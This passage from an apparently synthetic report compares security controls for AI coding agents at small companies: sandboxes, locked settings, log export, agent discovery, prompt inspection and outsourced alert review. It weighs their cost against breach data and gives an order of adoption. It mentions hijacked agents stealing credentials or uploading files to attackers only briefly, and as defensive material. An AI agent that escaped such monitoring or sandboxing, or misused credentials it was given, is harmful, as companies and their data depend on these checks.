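| Approach | Work it saves | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Outsourced detection | Most first reviews of alerts, including at night | Prompts and tool calls, unless the provider receives them |
| Bundled suite | Separate contracts, consoles and installations | Agents that the vendor doesn't support |
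| One approved agent with fixed settings | Several sets of rules and log formats | Other agents, and mistakes within the permitted limits |
| Agents in a virtual machine or a provider's cloud | Protecting the rest of the laptop from the agent | Data and credentials that the company gives the agent |
| No local agents for sensitive work | Most checks on how agents use sensitive data | Employees who break the rule, and sensitive data still on the laptop |

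Outsourced detection is already common among small and medium businesses. The provider's analysts review EDR alerts and contact the company if something looks wrong. In interviews for the UK survey, organisations with small teams valued having someone available at all hours. Microsoft sells such a service for Defender but says only that the price varies by plan.

In both companies' budgets, reviewing alerts internally costs about $13 per employee a month. A provider that charged $10 would save the company money if it handled every alert. If the company still had to investigate a third of them, the provider would replace only about $9 of work and the company would lose money. A company might still reasonably pay more for cover at night or for expertise it can't hire.

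An outside analyst knows less about the company's work than its own staff do, so when an agent uploads a file to a new address, the provider may have to ask whether the developer wanted that. Even a provider that works all night is likely to be too slow to stop something like the .env theft. Before signing, a company should ask whether the provider receives agents' event logs, whether it may stop an agent without asking first, and how it protects its own access to customers' systems. *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), written for small businesses, also refers readers to a list of questions for these providers.

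A bundled suite is often a good deal if the company already uses the vendor's other products. Microsoft's two suites cost $15 together instead of $20, and an administrator can manage both without installing another vendor's software. But not every part of the bundle works with local agents yet, and Purview's DLP for them is still to come.

Approving only one agent probably saves the most work for the least money. The company has to write and test only one configuration, and all the agent logs have the same format. Employees who need something the approved agent can't do may turn to an unapproved one, so the company should make it easy to request an exception.

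Running the agent in a virtual machine keeps it away from the employee's other files and saved logins, as long as nobody copies them in. Running it in a provider's cloud separates it further, because the agent never runs on the laptop. In both cases, EDR on the laptop records little or nothing of what the agent does, and an agent with a powerful key can still damage the systems the key gives it access to.

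Keeping local agents away from sensitive work is the cheapest approach on the list, and it follows the six agencies' advice. It's difficult, though, when an employee handles sensitive and ordinary work on the same laptop. If a payroll manager uses an agent only to format a newsletter, the agent can still access the payroll files. Using a separate account or laptop for sensitive work would solve this but would be less convenient.

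### Is the full set proportionate?

One argument for the full set of controls is that an agent's permissions don't shrink with the size of the company. In a company of 25, one person may have access to the website, the customer database and the bank account, so a single hijacked agent could do more damage than in a large company that divides these duties. The six agencies call monitoring essential and don't exempt small organisations.

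*The CISO Guide to Endpoint Control and Prevention (ECP)*, from the newsletter softwareanalyst, argues that EDR gives only a partial view of agents, so organisations need an additional layer that controls prompts, tool calls and data. It predicts that organisations relying only on traditional detection and response will fail. Its authors worked closely with vendors that sell this layer. The argument is about security in general and includes no estimate of what a small company would gain.

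The case against buying these controls is that most small companies don't lose enough money to security incidents to justify the expense. In the DSIT survey, the median cost of a business's most disruptive breach was £0, and 95% of the micro and small businesses that had a breach put the cost at £4,000 or less. The smaller company's controls would cost several times that every year. One medium-sized business also told the researchers that "You can take it too far" with security measures and make it harder for people to do their jobs.

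These loss figures are weak evidence about agents, though, because phishing was by far the most common type of breach and few businesses had adopted AI tools at the time. The researchers also warn that surveys of this size often miss rare but very expensive incidents. A company that stores medical records or can change its customers' systems could lose far more than the typical respondent.

After the first year, the full set of controls costs the smaller company $15,940 a year. If a serious leak would cost it $200,000, the controls break even only if they reduce the yearly chance of such a leak by about eight percentage points. Without the paid suites, alert review and automated analysis, the yearly cost falls to about $7,000, and the remaining controls need to reduce the chance by only 3.5 points.

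The full set of controls seems excessive for most companies of 25 people, but locked settings, a sandbox and narrow credentials seem reasonable and need little daily attention. A company of 150 has a stronger case for discovery and alert review, because its managers are less likely to know which agents people use and it can more easily give somebody time to respond to alerts.

### An order of adoption without a security specialist

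A team without a specialist should start with measures that work without anyone watching, and leave those that produce alerts until later.

1. **Write down what agents may do and which data they must not touch.** The company should name one person to answer questions and keep agents away from sensitive work for now. This takes a few hours, and the settings in every later step depend on it.
2. **Put the basic protections in place.** These are a second factor at sign-in, everyday accounts without administrator rights, prompt software updates, the EDR that the company already pays for, and backups that employees' accounts can't delete. They help against ordinary attacks as well, and they make it harder for an agent to turn off other controls or cause permanent damage.
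3. **Approve one agent and lock its settings.** The sandbox should be on, with a short list of permitted domains. This can block a transfer to an attacker's server without anyone having to read an alert.
4. **Take powerful credentials out of the agent's reach.** The company should begin with keys to live systems and customer data. This limits the damage if an attacker gets past the sandbox, and it also limits the agent's own mistakes.
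5. **Turn on the agent's log export, including tool details.** CodeNote leaves this step to teams of 50 or more, but the storage itself would cost ten users only about $20 a year at the assumed price, and nobody can recreate the records after an incident. The company has to tell employees first, but nobody needs to read the logs every day.
6. **Turn on agent discovery and check the results once a month.** This may require a Plan 2 licence. It works better once the company has an approved agent to offer people who are using something else.
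7. **Arrange for an outside provider to review EDR alerts.** By this stage, the company can give the provider a list of approved agents and the logs it needs to investigate them.
8. **Test prompt inspection and DLP on a few devices.** Both should begin in audit mode, with one or two types of data that the company most needs to protect. They come last because they create the most alerts and exceptions, and the company needs someone to handle these before it switches to blocking.
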